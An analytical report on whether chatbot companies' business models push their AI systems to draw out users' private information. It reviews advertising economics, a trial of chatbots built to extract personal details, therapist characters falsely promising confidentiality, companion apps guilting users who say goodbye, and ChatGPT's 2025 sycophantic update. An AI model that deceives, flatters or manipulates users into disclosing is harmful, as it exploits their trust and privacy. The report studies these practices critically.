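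The argument about training comes mostly from critics of companion apps. The Center for Humane Technology's *Your Companion Chatbot is Feeding on Your Data* describes a loop in which users' chats improve the model, the better model makes the companion more engaging, and people chat more. It also cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which sees great commercial potential in apps like Character.AI because their users' chats feed back into the model.

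Providers openly say they train on chats, but the idea that private chats are worth more to them than the same amount of ordinary conversation is only an assumption. Microsoft and Anthropic both say they remove or obscure sensitive data before training, which suggests that this data is not the valuable part. Users' reactions may matter more. When a user adds a heart to a sympathetic reply, a model can learn from it what comforts people, even after a filter has removed the user's name and diagnosis.

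An assistant that knows about someone's illness, job and family can also give advice that a new one can't until the user has explained everything again. Providers store such details and use them in answers, but this may not stop people from leaving, especially now that Gemini can import their old chats. Personalisation can also put people off. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) reports an experiment on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. People were less willing to use an agent that personalised without regard to their privacy preferences than one that didn't personalise at all.

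Past chats and memory can influence ads, according to OpenAI's documents. The company's ad business is growing quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised ad revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at $1 billion at the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) put it at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion by early December, though the latest figure followed the Cyber Monday shopping peak.

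These figures don't measure how much of the money depends on personal details. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) built an economic model of a chatbot company that sells both ads and subscriptions. They had to assume that a better answer makes the ad beside it more valuable, because existing studies don't measure this directly.

Advertisers also don't need every kind of disclosure. A mattress company would like to know that a man is moving into a small flat next month and has $300 to spend, but it would gain little from knowing why his marriage ended. OpenAI keeps ads out of sensitive conversations. Advertising therefore mainly gives a chatbot company a reason to learn about people's plans and wants, although people often reveal these in the same story as their secrets.

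*Living with AI Companions* (2026) is a fairly direct test of the idea that disclosure keeps people subscribed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 had stopped using the app. Those who had disclosed more at the start were no more likely to have stayed (odds ratio 0.85, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.09). How intensively people used the app did predict staying (odds ratio 1.95), as well as how much they disclosed a year later.

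This suggests that heavy use leads to disclosure more than disclosure leads to heavy use. The study relied on users' own reports and lost more than half of its participants, so it can't rule out a modest effect of disclosure on use. It also measured continued use, not payment. Still, the claim that a companion app retains people by getting them to confide needs better evidence than its plausibility.

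### How the source of revenue changes the motive

| Source of revenue | What a longer chat does for the provider | What a more personal chat could do |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Creates more chances to show an ad, but costs more computing | Improve the choice of ads |
| Flat subscription | Costs more computing and brings in nothing extra | Make the user less likely to cancel |
| Payment per message, or in-app currency | Brings in more money directly | Make the user keep paying to talk |
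| Business contracts | Depends on how the customer pays | Improve the service, but usually not the training data |

Under a flat subscription, the most profitable customer pays every month and writes very little. The provider, unlike an app that charges per message, therefore has a reason not to prolong conversations.

A subscription removes the ad motive but leaves the others. ChatGPT Plus has no ads, yet OpenAI trains on its users' chats by default. Anthropic shows no ads at all, but it also trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out. Both companies also need subscribers to renew. OpenAI reasons in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want it to do more and will "subscribe for the long haul".

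Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues against ads with the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress and habits, whereas one with ads might also look for a chance to sell something. This is a good argument that ads can bias advice, but it doesn't show that they lead to more personal questions. The ad-free assistant would probably ask more of them, to find out about the user's stress.

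Companion apps make money in several ways. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi by following a script from sign-up to cancelling a paid subscription. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad whenever the user opened a chat, and when the user closed one, a pop-up suggested similar characters. Linky had daily tasks and slot-machine games. The researchers found design tricks in all five apps that served to increase spending and use. Replika gave users a long survey about their desires and mental health during sign-up, before the companion had said anything.

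### The critics' case

Zoë Hitzig worked at OpenAI for two years on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day OpenAI began testing ads, and explained why in a *New York Times* essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes her argument at some length.

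Hitzig accepts advertising in principle. In a passage that Futurism quotes, she grants that AI is expensive to run and that ads can pay for it. But she says people told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda", and that ads based on those conversations, which OpenAI has stored, could manipulate people.

She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later versions would not, because an advertising business "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She compared this with Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then abandoned those promises.

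Part of her prediction has held up. Two months after ads began, OpenAI loosened its rules on which conversations can carry them. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. It links his earlier reversal on ads to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. However, OpenAI still says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and no outside study has shown otherwise.

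Hitzig's argument is mainly about how a company will use the conversations it already has. To explain why a company would try to draw out more, we have to add that old disclosures go out of date. Someone who was looking for a flat in March has found one by June, so an advertiser needs newer information. This seems right, but it again applies more to people's plans than to their secrets.

In *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (2025), Jennifer King, who led the study of six companies' policies, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that companies' incentives to gather as much consumer data as possible "are immense". She argued that chatbots imitate human conversation, flatter people and keep talking for as long as the user does, and that every further message is another chance to collect data. She attributed this to a business model that AI companies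 inherited from social media.

Even without ads, King says, companies will have more reasons to ask for personal information, because agents will need a great deal of it for tasks as ordinary as booking a flight. King adds that a company offering a general chatbot has no professional duty to put users' wellbeing above its business, whereas US health privacy law restricts how a doctor's software can use the same information.

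In November 2025, King also predicted that every developer would consider putting ads in chats. Two months later OpenAI announced plans to do so, and Anthropic publicly decided against it. The testimony's weakest claim is that companies make chatbots flattering to increase engagement. King supports it with an opinion article, and training on users' ratings can also make a chatbot flattering even when the company isn't trying to increase engagement.

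### What holds companies back

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and promises to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. In August 2025, the company said that less time in the product often means that ChatGPT worked, and it began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions.

The commitment is narrower than it sounds. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign of usefulness. Anthropic counts both return visits and time spent as measures of engagement. Any subscription company would want to track return visits, and doing so doesn't mean training a model to increase them. But a promise about time doesn't cover how much people disclose, since one well-placed question can draw out more in a minute than an hour of small talk.

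Losing users' trust may restrain a company more than any promise it makes. Ji and colleagues point out that people who worry about ads may leave out details the assistant needs, which makes its answers worse. They cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation once ads arrived. Advertising could therefore discourage users from sharing the extra personal information it might lead a company to want.

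So far there is little public sign of this. About six weeks into the US test, OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said few people dismissed the ads. It gave no figures, and such measures might not capture people who keep using ChatGPT but tell it less.

People seem to value privacy when they understand the choice. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of American users, found that people said they would pay more for privacy when the task was more sensitive. They would pay most to keep other people from reading their chats. In an experiment, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) found that users of personalised AI were willing to overpay for a guarantee that their data wouldn't leak. A provider could earn money by meeting this demand, although no real company can guarantee that data will never leak. The survey also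 found that people acted on their concerns only as far as their knowledge allowed, so a company has less to fear from practices that users don't know about.

Storing users' secrets also creates legal and security risks, since a company that keeps a diagnosis could leak it. King's testimony cites BetterHelp, an online counselling company that had to pay $7.8 million under a 2023 order, which also banned it from sharing sensitive health data for advertising.

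Users often benefit from being asked about themselves, which is the restraint critics mention least. Someone trying to understand a blood test will get a better explanation after mentioning the medicine they take. An assistant that avoided discussing the rent and the drinking would have protected the privacy of the woman whose marriage was failing, but it would not have helped her. A provider that asks only what it needs for a good answer can persuade her to renew her subscription without working against her interests.

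Ads can help some users too. Altman defends them as a way to offer better AI to people who can't afford a subscription. In Ji and colleagues' model, ad revenue funds useful service for some people who would otherwise get none. But other users lose, including subscribers who see no ads and pay more for the same service. A moderate limit on ads can be better for consumers overall than either a ban or no limit. The model includes only one company, so competition between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could change these results.

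### The company's choice as an inequality

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models a company that shows an ad only if the immediate revenue exceeds the long-term value of keeping that user ad-free. We can write the choice about disclosure in a similar way. A company gains from drawing out one more disclosure if

t + a + r > s + p × h

Here t is the disclosure's value for training, a is the extra ad revenue, and r is the extra revenue from users who stay longer. Among the terms for losses, s is the revenue lost when users trust the company less, p is the probability that the disclosure leads to a breach, lawsuit or fine, and h is the cost if it does. No company is known to use this formula, and nobody outside the companies can fill in the numbers, but rough figures give a sense of scale.

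ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users, so ad revenue of $2 billion a year comes to less than $2 per user. Many users see no ads, so the average for those who do is higher. If more personal chats raised this revenue by 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, OpenAI would gain at most ten cents per user a year. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, so losing one would cancel the gain from about 2,400 users. On these numbers, even a small loss of trust among paying users would make it unprofitable to draw out more personal chats for ads.

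Legal penalties look like a much weaker restraint. A penalty the size of BetterHelp's, spread over a billion users, would come to less than a cent per user. Regulators could demand far more from a larger company, but a provider that expected only a penalty the size of BetterHelp's would have little reason to change its design.

Several facts could change whether a company gains from hearing more. OpenAI could estimate a by comparing what it earns from personalised and contextual ads. If the difference is large, the motive is much stronger than in the example. If users can't tell why a chatbot asks a question, s may be close to zero. A company short of cash may care more about this year's ad revenue than about trust it might lose later. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* makes the related point that a stock-market listing would increase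 the pressure on OpenAI to grow quickly.

The inequality can also hold when the question is good for the user. If the gain comes from r because the answer improved, the user and the company both benefit. If it comes mostly from a, the company may benefit from a question that did nothing for the user.

### From an incentive to a chatbot's behaviour

A company may have an incentive to draw out disclosures, it may act on that incentive, and a model may learn to draw out disclosures without anyone intending it. These are separate claims that people often confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

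Public documents and economic reasoning can show that a company has an incentive to draw out more disclosure, and they do so reasonably well for ads and for products that earn more from longer chats. Showing that a company acts on this incentive would take evidence such as an internal target for disclosure, or a test in which managers chose the chatbot version that got people to reveal more. The companion apps' pop-ups and games show companies acting on an incentive to increase use and spending, but apart from Replika's survey, they provide little evidence about disclosure.

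A model could learn to draw out more personal information even at a company with no ads and good intentions, because users reward replies that end with a personal question. Training experiments would be needed to show whether this happens in practice.

It can be hard to tell whether a company chose a chatbot's behaviour or produced it by accident, as the 2025 dispute over ChatGPT's flattery shows. The Decoder reports that Hitzig accused OpenAI, in an essay, of optimising for engagement and making the chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings. OpenAI says that an update made the model too agreeable, and that it then withdrew the update and changed how it used feedback. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can produce a behaviour by accident and then be slow to remove it because users like it.

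The distinction also affects which remedies would work. A ban on personalised ads would weaken one incentive, but it wouldn't change what a model learns from users' hearts. A promise not to seek disclosures wouldn't prevent that learning either, unless the company also tested for it. Anthropic cites a similar problem as a reason to avoid ads, writing that its understanding of how models turn goals into specific behaviours "is still developing". The same uncertainty applies to a model trained to please subscribers.

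## How much more people reveal when a chatbot is built to ask

A company's incentive to draw out private details would matter little if people ignored a chatbot's questions. Experiments can test whether people answer by comparing how much they reveal to chatbots that ask for personal information and to chatbots that don't.

### A trial of four conversational styles

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, paid them $4 for about 20 minutes, and randomly assigned each to one of 12 chatbots. The chatbots combined four conversational styles with three freely available language models: Mistral 7B and the small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3.

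Participants could talk about whatever they liked. They knew only that the study concerned their experience with a chatbot. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and let them withdraw their data.

| Style | What the chatbot did | Personal details collected | False details | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chatted, with no aim of collecting anything | Fewest, usually close to none | Rare | High |
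| Direct | Asked openly for personal details | Most | More common | Lower than for ordinary and reciprocal |
| Benefit first | Answered the request, then asked | Most, about level with direct | More common | Lower than for ordinary |
| Reciprocal | Answered, sympathised, told short stories about other people, promised confidentiality and asked | Fewer than direct or benefit first, but well above ordinary | Rare | No significant difference from ordinary |

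A program counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names to credit card numbers. Its results agreed well with a human coder's on a sample of 60 conversations.

The researchers expected the benefit-first style to collect the most information, but it collected no more than the direct style. One likely reason is that the two styles were more alike than planned. In 54% of the direct conversations, the chatbot answered the user's request before asking for anything, without being instructed to.

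The paper calls the reciprocal style the most effective, meaning that it collected a good deal of personal information without making people suspicious, not that it collected the most. People who talked to the direct and benefit-first chatbots more often said they had given false or incomplete details. The researchers could use Prolific records to check 41 people who admitted to lying, and they confirmed that 40 had. Of those 40, 33 had talked to a direct or benefit-first chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to an ordinary one. The reciprocal chatbot's low number is more informative than the ordinary one's, because it asked for personal details about as often as the direct and benefit-first chatbots did, while the ordinary one rarely gave anyone a reason to lie.

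The questions may explain some of the difference. One person who wanted advice on changing jobs expected questions about skills, but the benefit-first chatbot asked for a name and age. People expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot, and one wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." The reciprocal chatbot's questions followed more naturally from what people had brought up. A few people still found its stories inauthentic, and one asked why an AI needed the information.

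The larger Llama model collected more personal information than either small model. It often asked several questions at once, and people noticed that it asked for too much, but they didn't trust it less or consider it a greater privacy risk. Mistral tended to stop asking after the first few exchanges. All three models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the trial may understate what a current model built for this purpose could collect.

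### What the trial counted

People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They revealed health conditions and incomes less often. The trial is therefore better evidence about the disclosure of ordinary biographical facts than about intimate disclosures like those of the woman with the failing marriage.

Counting details also gives a hobby the same weight as a diagnosis. One participant asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice, and it asked how the couple had met. The participant replied that they had met at 16 and that their mother had opposed the relationship and still did. A family conflict like this reveals much more than a nationality but might add no more to the total. The reciprocal chatbots could have collected fewer details but more revealing information overall, and the published counts can't show whether they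 did.

### The comparison with a web form

The researchers also showed 50 other people a web form that offered a more personal chat in return for details such as age, income and religion. Only 12 people (24%) gave any. But 39 of the 40 people who talked to the benefit-first chatbot on the large Llama model disclosed something, as did 40 of the 43 who talked to the reciprocal one.

This gap probably overstates the effect of conversation. The researchers recruited the form group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, and they compared it with the two chatbots that had collected the most data. The form also had a button for continuing without giving any data. To refuse a chatbot, people had to ignore its question or object to it, which many find awkward even with a machine. But commercial chatbots don't usually have such a button either, so this part of the gap may well carry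 over to them.

Zhan and colleagues also compare the 6% of people who completed every field of the form with the 84% to 88% of questions that people answered in the chats. This comparison is weaker because the first figure counts people and the second counts answers, so someone who left just one field blank is excluded from the 6%. All three people who completed the form gave false information.

### Whether it helps if the chatbot opens up first

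When one friend confides in another, the other often confides in return. The trial can't show whether this also happens with chatbots, because the reciprocal style added sympathy, stories, reassurance and a promise of confidentiality together. Adding them to the benefit-first style lowered the number of details collected. The increase over the ordinary chatbot could have come entirely from asking for details.

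An older experiment kept the questions the same and varied how much the chatbot talked about itself. *I Hear You, I Feel You* (Lee, Yamashita and colleagues, 2020) reports the study, and *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes it at length. For three weeks, 47 university students in Japan spent seven to ten minutes a day with a chatbot that mostly followed a script. It asked all of them about their day and, every other day, asked two sensitive questions, such as whether a friend, relative or stranger had ever abused them.

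The three groups differed in what the chatbot did between the daily questions and the sensitive ones. In one group, it made small talk and said little about itself. In another, it described feelings and experiences that the researchers had based on a real counsellor's background. In the third, it made no small talk.

Students whose chatbot disclosed the most about itself wrote the longest answers to the sensitive questions, and students whose chatbot made no small talk wrote the shortest. Both groups that had small talk also expressed more feelings than the group that didn't. One student who had talked to the most open chatbot said, "I felt it was my responsibility to answer its questions seriously." But the groups revealed similar amounts of factual information, and the chatbot's openness didn't make the students' accounts of their day deeper.

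The group without small talk is a poor baseline, because its chatbot was less sociable in every way. It is better to compare the two small-talk groups, where students wrote longer answers when the chatbot disclosed more about itself but did not express significantly more feeling. The analysis, as Lee describes it, also seems to treat each student's many answers as independent evidence, which would make the differences look more certain than they were.

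Park, Park and Seo made a cleaner comparison in *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*. They gave students one of two chatbots with the same questionnaire about stress, and the only difference was that one shared worries of its own first. Students who used that one named the causes of their stress more concretely. This supports the idea that an example from the chatbot helps people answer, at least when the example is about the same subject as the question.

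### The robot that talked too much

By contrast, Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, found that people disclosed less when a robot talked more about itself. Fifty people spent about 17 minutes sorting plastic pipe fittings next to an industrial robot arm that made conversation using GPT-4o. The robot said little about itself to half of them, but often told the others about invented experiences, including conversations it had supposedly had with other people.

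The researchers' statistical model estimates this effect at −0.46 in log-odds, so the odds of a more personal remark were about 37% lower. The model also distinguishes replies to the robot from remarks that people volunteered, and for replies it adds back 0.45. On the usual reading of such a model, the effect nearly disappears when people are answering the robot:

−0.46 + 0.45 = −0.01

The open robot therefore seems to have discouraged people from volunteering things but hardly changed how they answered it. With both robots, people disclosed much more when replying than when speaking unprompted.

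Pineda and colleagues suggest three reasons for the contrast with earlier work. Personal stories may seem odd coming from a robot arm plainly meant for moving pipes. People may also have found the stories fake, and some didn't regard them as self-disclosure. Finally, participants may have worried that a robot that repeated other people's conversations would repeat theirs. One participant thought "it's just gonna share what I say to like another worker later on" and said nothing more.

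The last explanation fits the other evidence best. Chiu and Foote's interviewees confided in their companions partly because a companion couldn't gossip to anyone they knew, whereas this robot appeared to gossip. Lee and colleagues' chatbot talked about its own supposed past. The reciprocal chatbot in the 2025 trial also told stories about other people, but it promised confidentiality, and its users were alone at a computer instead of in a simulated workplace. None of these experiments varied only the promise of confidentiality, so its effect is unknown.

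The setting probably matters too, since a student answering questions about stress expects a personal conversation and someone sorting pipe fittings may not want one. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that a chatbot's self-disclosure helps only when people find it relevant and appropriate.

A sympathetic manner also seems to have a modest effect. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites studies in which people disclosed more to machines that seemed empathetic. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), people noticed when a robot showed more signs of listening, but the information and feelings they shared showed only slight upward trends, and disclosure didn't differ significantly between groups. Across these experiments, asking for personal details has a larger and more consistent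 effect than opening up or listening well. A friendly style may matter more for whether people answer truthfully and feel comfortable answering.

### Therapist characters that promise confidentiality

Character.AI lets users create characters for others to talk to, many of which present themselves as therapists. The company's model writes the characters' replies. The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint to US authorities, describes tests of popular therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, a similar service.

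The Character.AI character, which had over 46 million interactions, told the tester that anything they shared was confidential unless a court demanded it. Meta's character said the conversation was "completely confidential" and that US health privacy law protected it. Neither claim was true. According to the Consumer Federation of America, Character.AI's privacy policy let the company use chats for training, new products and marketing, and Meta's policies let it use chats for advertising and share them with third parties.

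The complaint also quotes a 404 Media reporter's conversation with a therapist character on Meta's service. After the reporter mentioned severe depression, the character falsely promised complete confidentiality and, in the same sentence, asked how that made the reporter feel about sharing what was on their mind.

In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five more Character.AI characters for the consumer groups US PIRG Education Fund and Consumer Federation of America. One researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressants, and had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character. When the researcher asked about confidentiality, all five promised it. One wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise."

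These promises don't prove that Character.AI set out to collect more secrets, because a language model playing a therapist tends to say what real therapists say, including promises of confidentiality. But the company could prevent false promises from reaching users, and according to the complaint, ChatGPT made no such promise in a comparable test. The reason for the false promise makes little difference to someone deciding whether to mention abuse or an affair.

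The tests also don't measure how much the promises increase disclosure. The researchers had asked about confidentiality, so the answers don't show how often a character promises it unprompted. The patient in the 2026 test was fictional, so that test couldn't show how a real person would respond to the chatbot.

### Goodbyes, emails and follow-up questions

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In about two fifths of cases, the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that it had more to say. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, similar replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

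That multiple is so large partly because people normally write very little after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did, and the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app. The experiments measured continued engagement rather than disclosure, and someone who stays to argue with a chatbot may write several more messages without revealing anything private. Still, the results are good evidence that commercial companion apps use tactics that keep people talking, which gives users more opportunities to disclose.

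Some apps also contact people who have stopped using them. After the Consumer Federation of America's tester stopped using Character.AI, the company sent emails promoting ten therapist characters over the next 18 days. According to the subject line, a therapy bot had sent a message, and the preview showed part of it. The emails did not include the warning shown at the start of a chat that the character was not a real person or licensed professional. Hengesbach and Winters also received follow-up emails. They noted that Character.AI's chats showed no timestamps, which may make it harder to notice how long a conversation has lasted.

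A company can bring users back by email without asking them for anything personal. Some users welcome the attention, but others don't. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees talked to characters on the Chinese app Xingye every day but had turned off their unprompted messages.

There is less evidence about follow-up questions. In the transcripts that Hengesbach and Winters published, the characters often ended a reply with a question. One psychiatrist character agreed to discuss stopping an antidepressant and then asked when the user had last missed a dose. A real psychiatrist would also need to know this but would have to keep the answer confidential.

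Larger audits are possible. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), produced with psychiatrists at Stanford, drew on more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps, covering 13 conditions. It assessed whether the apps were safe for teenagers, not how much they got users to reveal. A similar audit could count the personal questions each app asks and judge how many the user's request required. Comparing apps that earn money from longer chats with apps that don't would then give much more direct evidence about the incentive than a handful of transcripts.

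### From one session to years of use

The 2025 trial lasted one session, and its participants had no history with the chatbot. All of them had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific. They may have answered personal questions because they saw this as part of the job, or they may have learned to guard their details more carefully than most people, so the bias could run in either direction. Randomisation still makes the comparison between the four styles sound for these participants.

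Long use could make a chatbot's questions either more or less effective. After two years of use, a companion chatbot doesn't need to ask someone's age or job, and the person may have already shared their worst secret. Yet people might answer questions from a trusted companion that they would refuse from a new one. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, heavy users of Character.AI disclosed more a year later, but the survey couldn't separate the effect of the app's questions from that of the users' own habits.

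Lee and colleagues' three-week experiment suggests that a single session can miss differences in disclosure that emerge later. During the first week, the three groups disclosed similar amounts of thought and feeling in response to sensitive questions, and the gaps widened only from about the ninth day. The students' daily accounts of their moods became less emotional over the three weeks, perhaps because they had run out of new things to say. We can learn little from their willingness to return, since the researchers paid them $160 to complete the three weeks and sent reminders when they missed two tasks.

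Conversation length also matters in product tests. In Hengesbach and Winters' test, one therapist character first said that stopping an antidepressant safely often meant tapering under a doctor's guidance. Twenty-nine messages later, it gave the user its own plan for reducing the dose. An audit that ended after ten messages would have recorded only the cautious advice. A chatbot's questions could also change as a conversation becomes more intimate, so brief tests may miss the most personal ones.

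A better study would follow real users for several months and randomly assign them to versions of the same companion that differed only in how often they asked personal questions. It could classify each message as highly personal, mildly personal or not about the user, as *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) did, instead of counting biographical details. Companies are best placed to run this test because they control the product and already hold the conversations. If people disclosed less to a version that asked fewer questions but found it just as helpful, the extra questions would have drawn out information that users didn't need to give.

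## Whether training on conversations teaches a model to ask for more

The chatbots in the 2025 trial asked for personal details because the researchers had instructed them to. A model might also learn to do this in training, without being instructed. It could copy questions from stored conversations, learn that users react well to questions, or be rewarded for the information people give in reply. The first two could happen by accident, but someone would have to decide to reward the model for getting information.

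### Copying stored conversations

A model trained to predict the next words of a chat log learns when the chatbot in that log asked questions, so it will ask them at roughly the same rate. If 20% of the logged replies to people describing a divorce contain a personal question, a model that imitates them well will ask one in about 20% of such replies.

The rate of personal questions can rise if the company trains on only some of its logs. Suppose it keeps only long conversations, assuming that people stay in good ones, and 30% of the replies in those conversations contain personal questions. The new model will ask them in about 30% of its replies. If the company then trains the next model on the longest of the new conversations, the rate could rise again.

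A company can also discard the chatbot's replies before training. Jin, Xu and colleagues (*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 2025) trained a model at Meta on chats from WildChat, the public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. They kept the users' messages but had Meta's Llama model write new replies. A model trained this way can't copy ChatGPT's questions, but it can still learn from how people responded.

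### How a small advantage in reward can grow

Training a model on users' reactions can make it ask personal questions at a rate well above any found in the conversation logs. In an example with invented numbers, a model asks a personal question in 20% of its replies before training. These replies earn 0.1 more reward on average than the others, perhaps because more users add a heart or write back.

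Training of this kind usually aims for a high reward while keeping the new model close to the old one. A number called β sets the penalty for moving away from the old model, and a smaller β allows a bigger change. The best possible balance between the two aims follows a standard formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so we work out the right-hand side for each kind of reply and then divide by the total. Only the difference in reward matters, which lets us set the reward for a reply without a question to zero. With β = 0.05:

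question: 0.20 × exp(0.1 / 0.05) = 0.20 × 7.39 = 1.48

no question: 0.80 × exp(0) = 0.80

new share of questions: 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.80) = 65%

The company chose to reward replies that users like and picked a value for β. Nobody chose how often the model would ask for more, but the share of replies in which it did so rose from 20% to about 65%.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. With β = 0.5, the share would rise only to 23%. If users disliked the questions, so that asking lowered the reward by 0.1, the share would fall to 3% at the original β. Jin and colleagues used β = 0.01 in one of their methods. That value would push the share above 99% here, but their rewards are on a different scale, so it can't simply be carried over to this example. Training also often stops before it reaches the best balance. The example shows that a small, steady preference can have a large effect, but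 we need evidence from real systems to know whether users have that preference.

### Training on whether people keep talking

Chai, an app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, was early to use such signals. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a second model on the app's past chats to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent any further message. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

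This procedure doesn't change the chatbot's parameters, but choosing among replies can still change how often it asks questions. If 20% of candidates contain a personal question and the scoring model always prefers those, the chance that at least one of four contains a question is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

so users would see a personal question in 59% of replies. That is the most that selection could do here. A question is an obvious way to get one more message out of somebody, but Irvine and colleagues didn't count questions, so we don't know whether their scoring model favoured them.

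Chai's researchers found that a scoring model trained on 12 million logged replies lengthened the average conversation by about 51%, compared with the same chatbot without the scoring model. Each tenfold increase in the number of training replies added about 11 percentage points, and the gains had not levelled off at 24 million. These gains give companion apps a reason to keep their users' conversations. The researchers also published the anonymised chats they had used.

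Lengthening conversations and keeping users were somewhat different goals in a 30-day test with new users. Choosing replies that would keep the conversation going lengthened chats by 23.6% and raised retention, the share of people still using the app, by 12.1%. Choosing replies that users wouldn't ask the chatbot to rewrite lengthened chats by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. A company that mainly wants people to come back may therefore do better by avoiding bad replies than by trying to prolong each chat.

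Meta has gone further, repeatedly retraining its social chatbots on data from real use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, starting from Llama 3.1. Between July 2024 and April 2025, the company ran week-long tests of new versions against a baseline. Seven of the eight newly deployed models increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. This is better evidence than Chai's that training on users' behaviour works in a real product, though the headline results concern engagement rather than disclosure.

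### Learning from what people write back

Jin and colleagues relied on users' written feedback, a richer signal than hearts or conversation length. In 26.51% of user messages in WildChat, the user tried again after an unsatisfactory answer and included some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction. The researchers had the model revise its answer using the feedback, then trained it to prefer the revision to the original.

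Their other method used a language model to summarise each user's past conversations as a "persona", a short description of what that person tends to want. The model being trained generated 64 answers to a request, and a scoring model used the persona to pick the best and worst for that person. Both methods made the model better at following instructions and at tailoring its answers.

The persona method makes old conversations more valuable, because a fuller history gives the scoring model more information about the user. But it rewards answers that suit what the company already knows about someone, and doesn't reward finding out more. The users' preferences don't suggest much demand for intimacy either. Of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% preferred serious, formal and professional answers, while 4.9% preferred casual, friendly and humorous ones. Feedback from people like these could make an assistant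 less likely to ask about their lives, though Replika's users would probably give very different feedback.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is the best-documented case of user reactions helping to change a major product in a way its maker says it didn't intend. OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

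The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. The new version did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery, and released the update. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April and later added a sycophancy test.

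A habit of asking personal questions could go unnoticed in the same way. If users like the questions and no test counts them, the company will see only good results. The comparison is limited because OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much the ratings contributed. The failure also concerned agreement, and a chatbot that agrees with everything might ask fewer questions, since it has less reason to find out more before answering.

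OpenAI first explained the model's flattery in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery, which people may tire of or come to regret. But it might not discourage the model from asking personal questions, because people could be more satisfied in the long run with a chatbot that knows a lot about them.

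### Manipulation aimed at a few users

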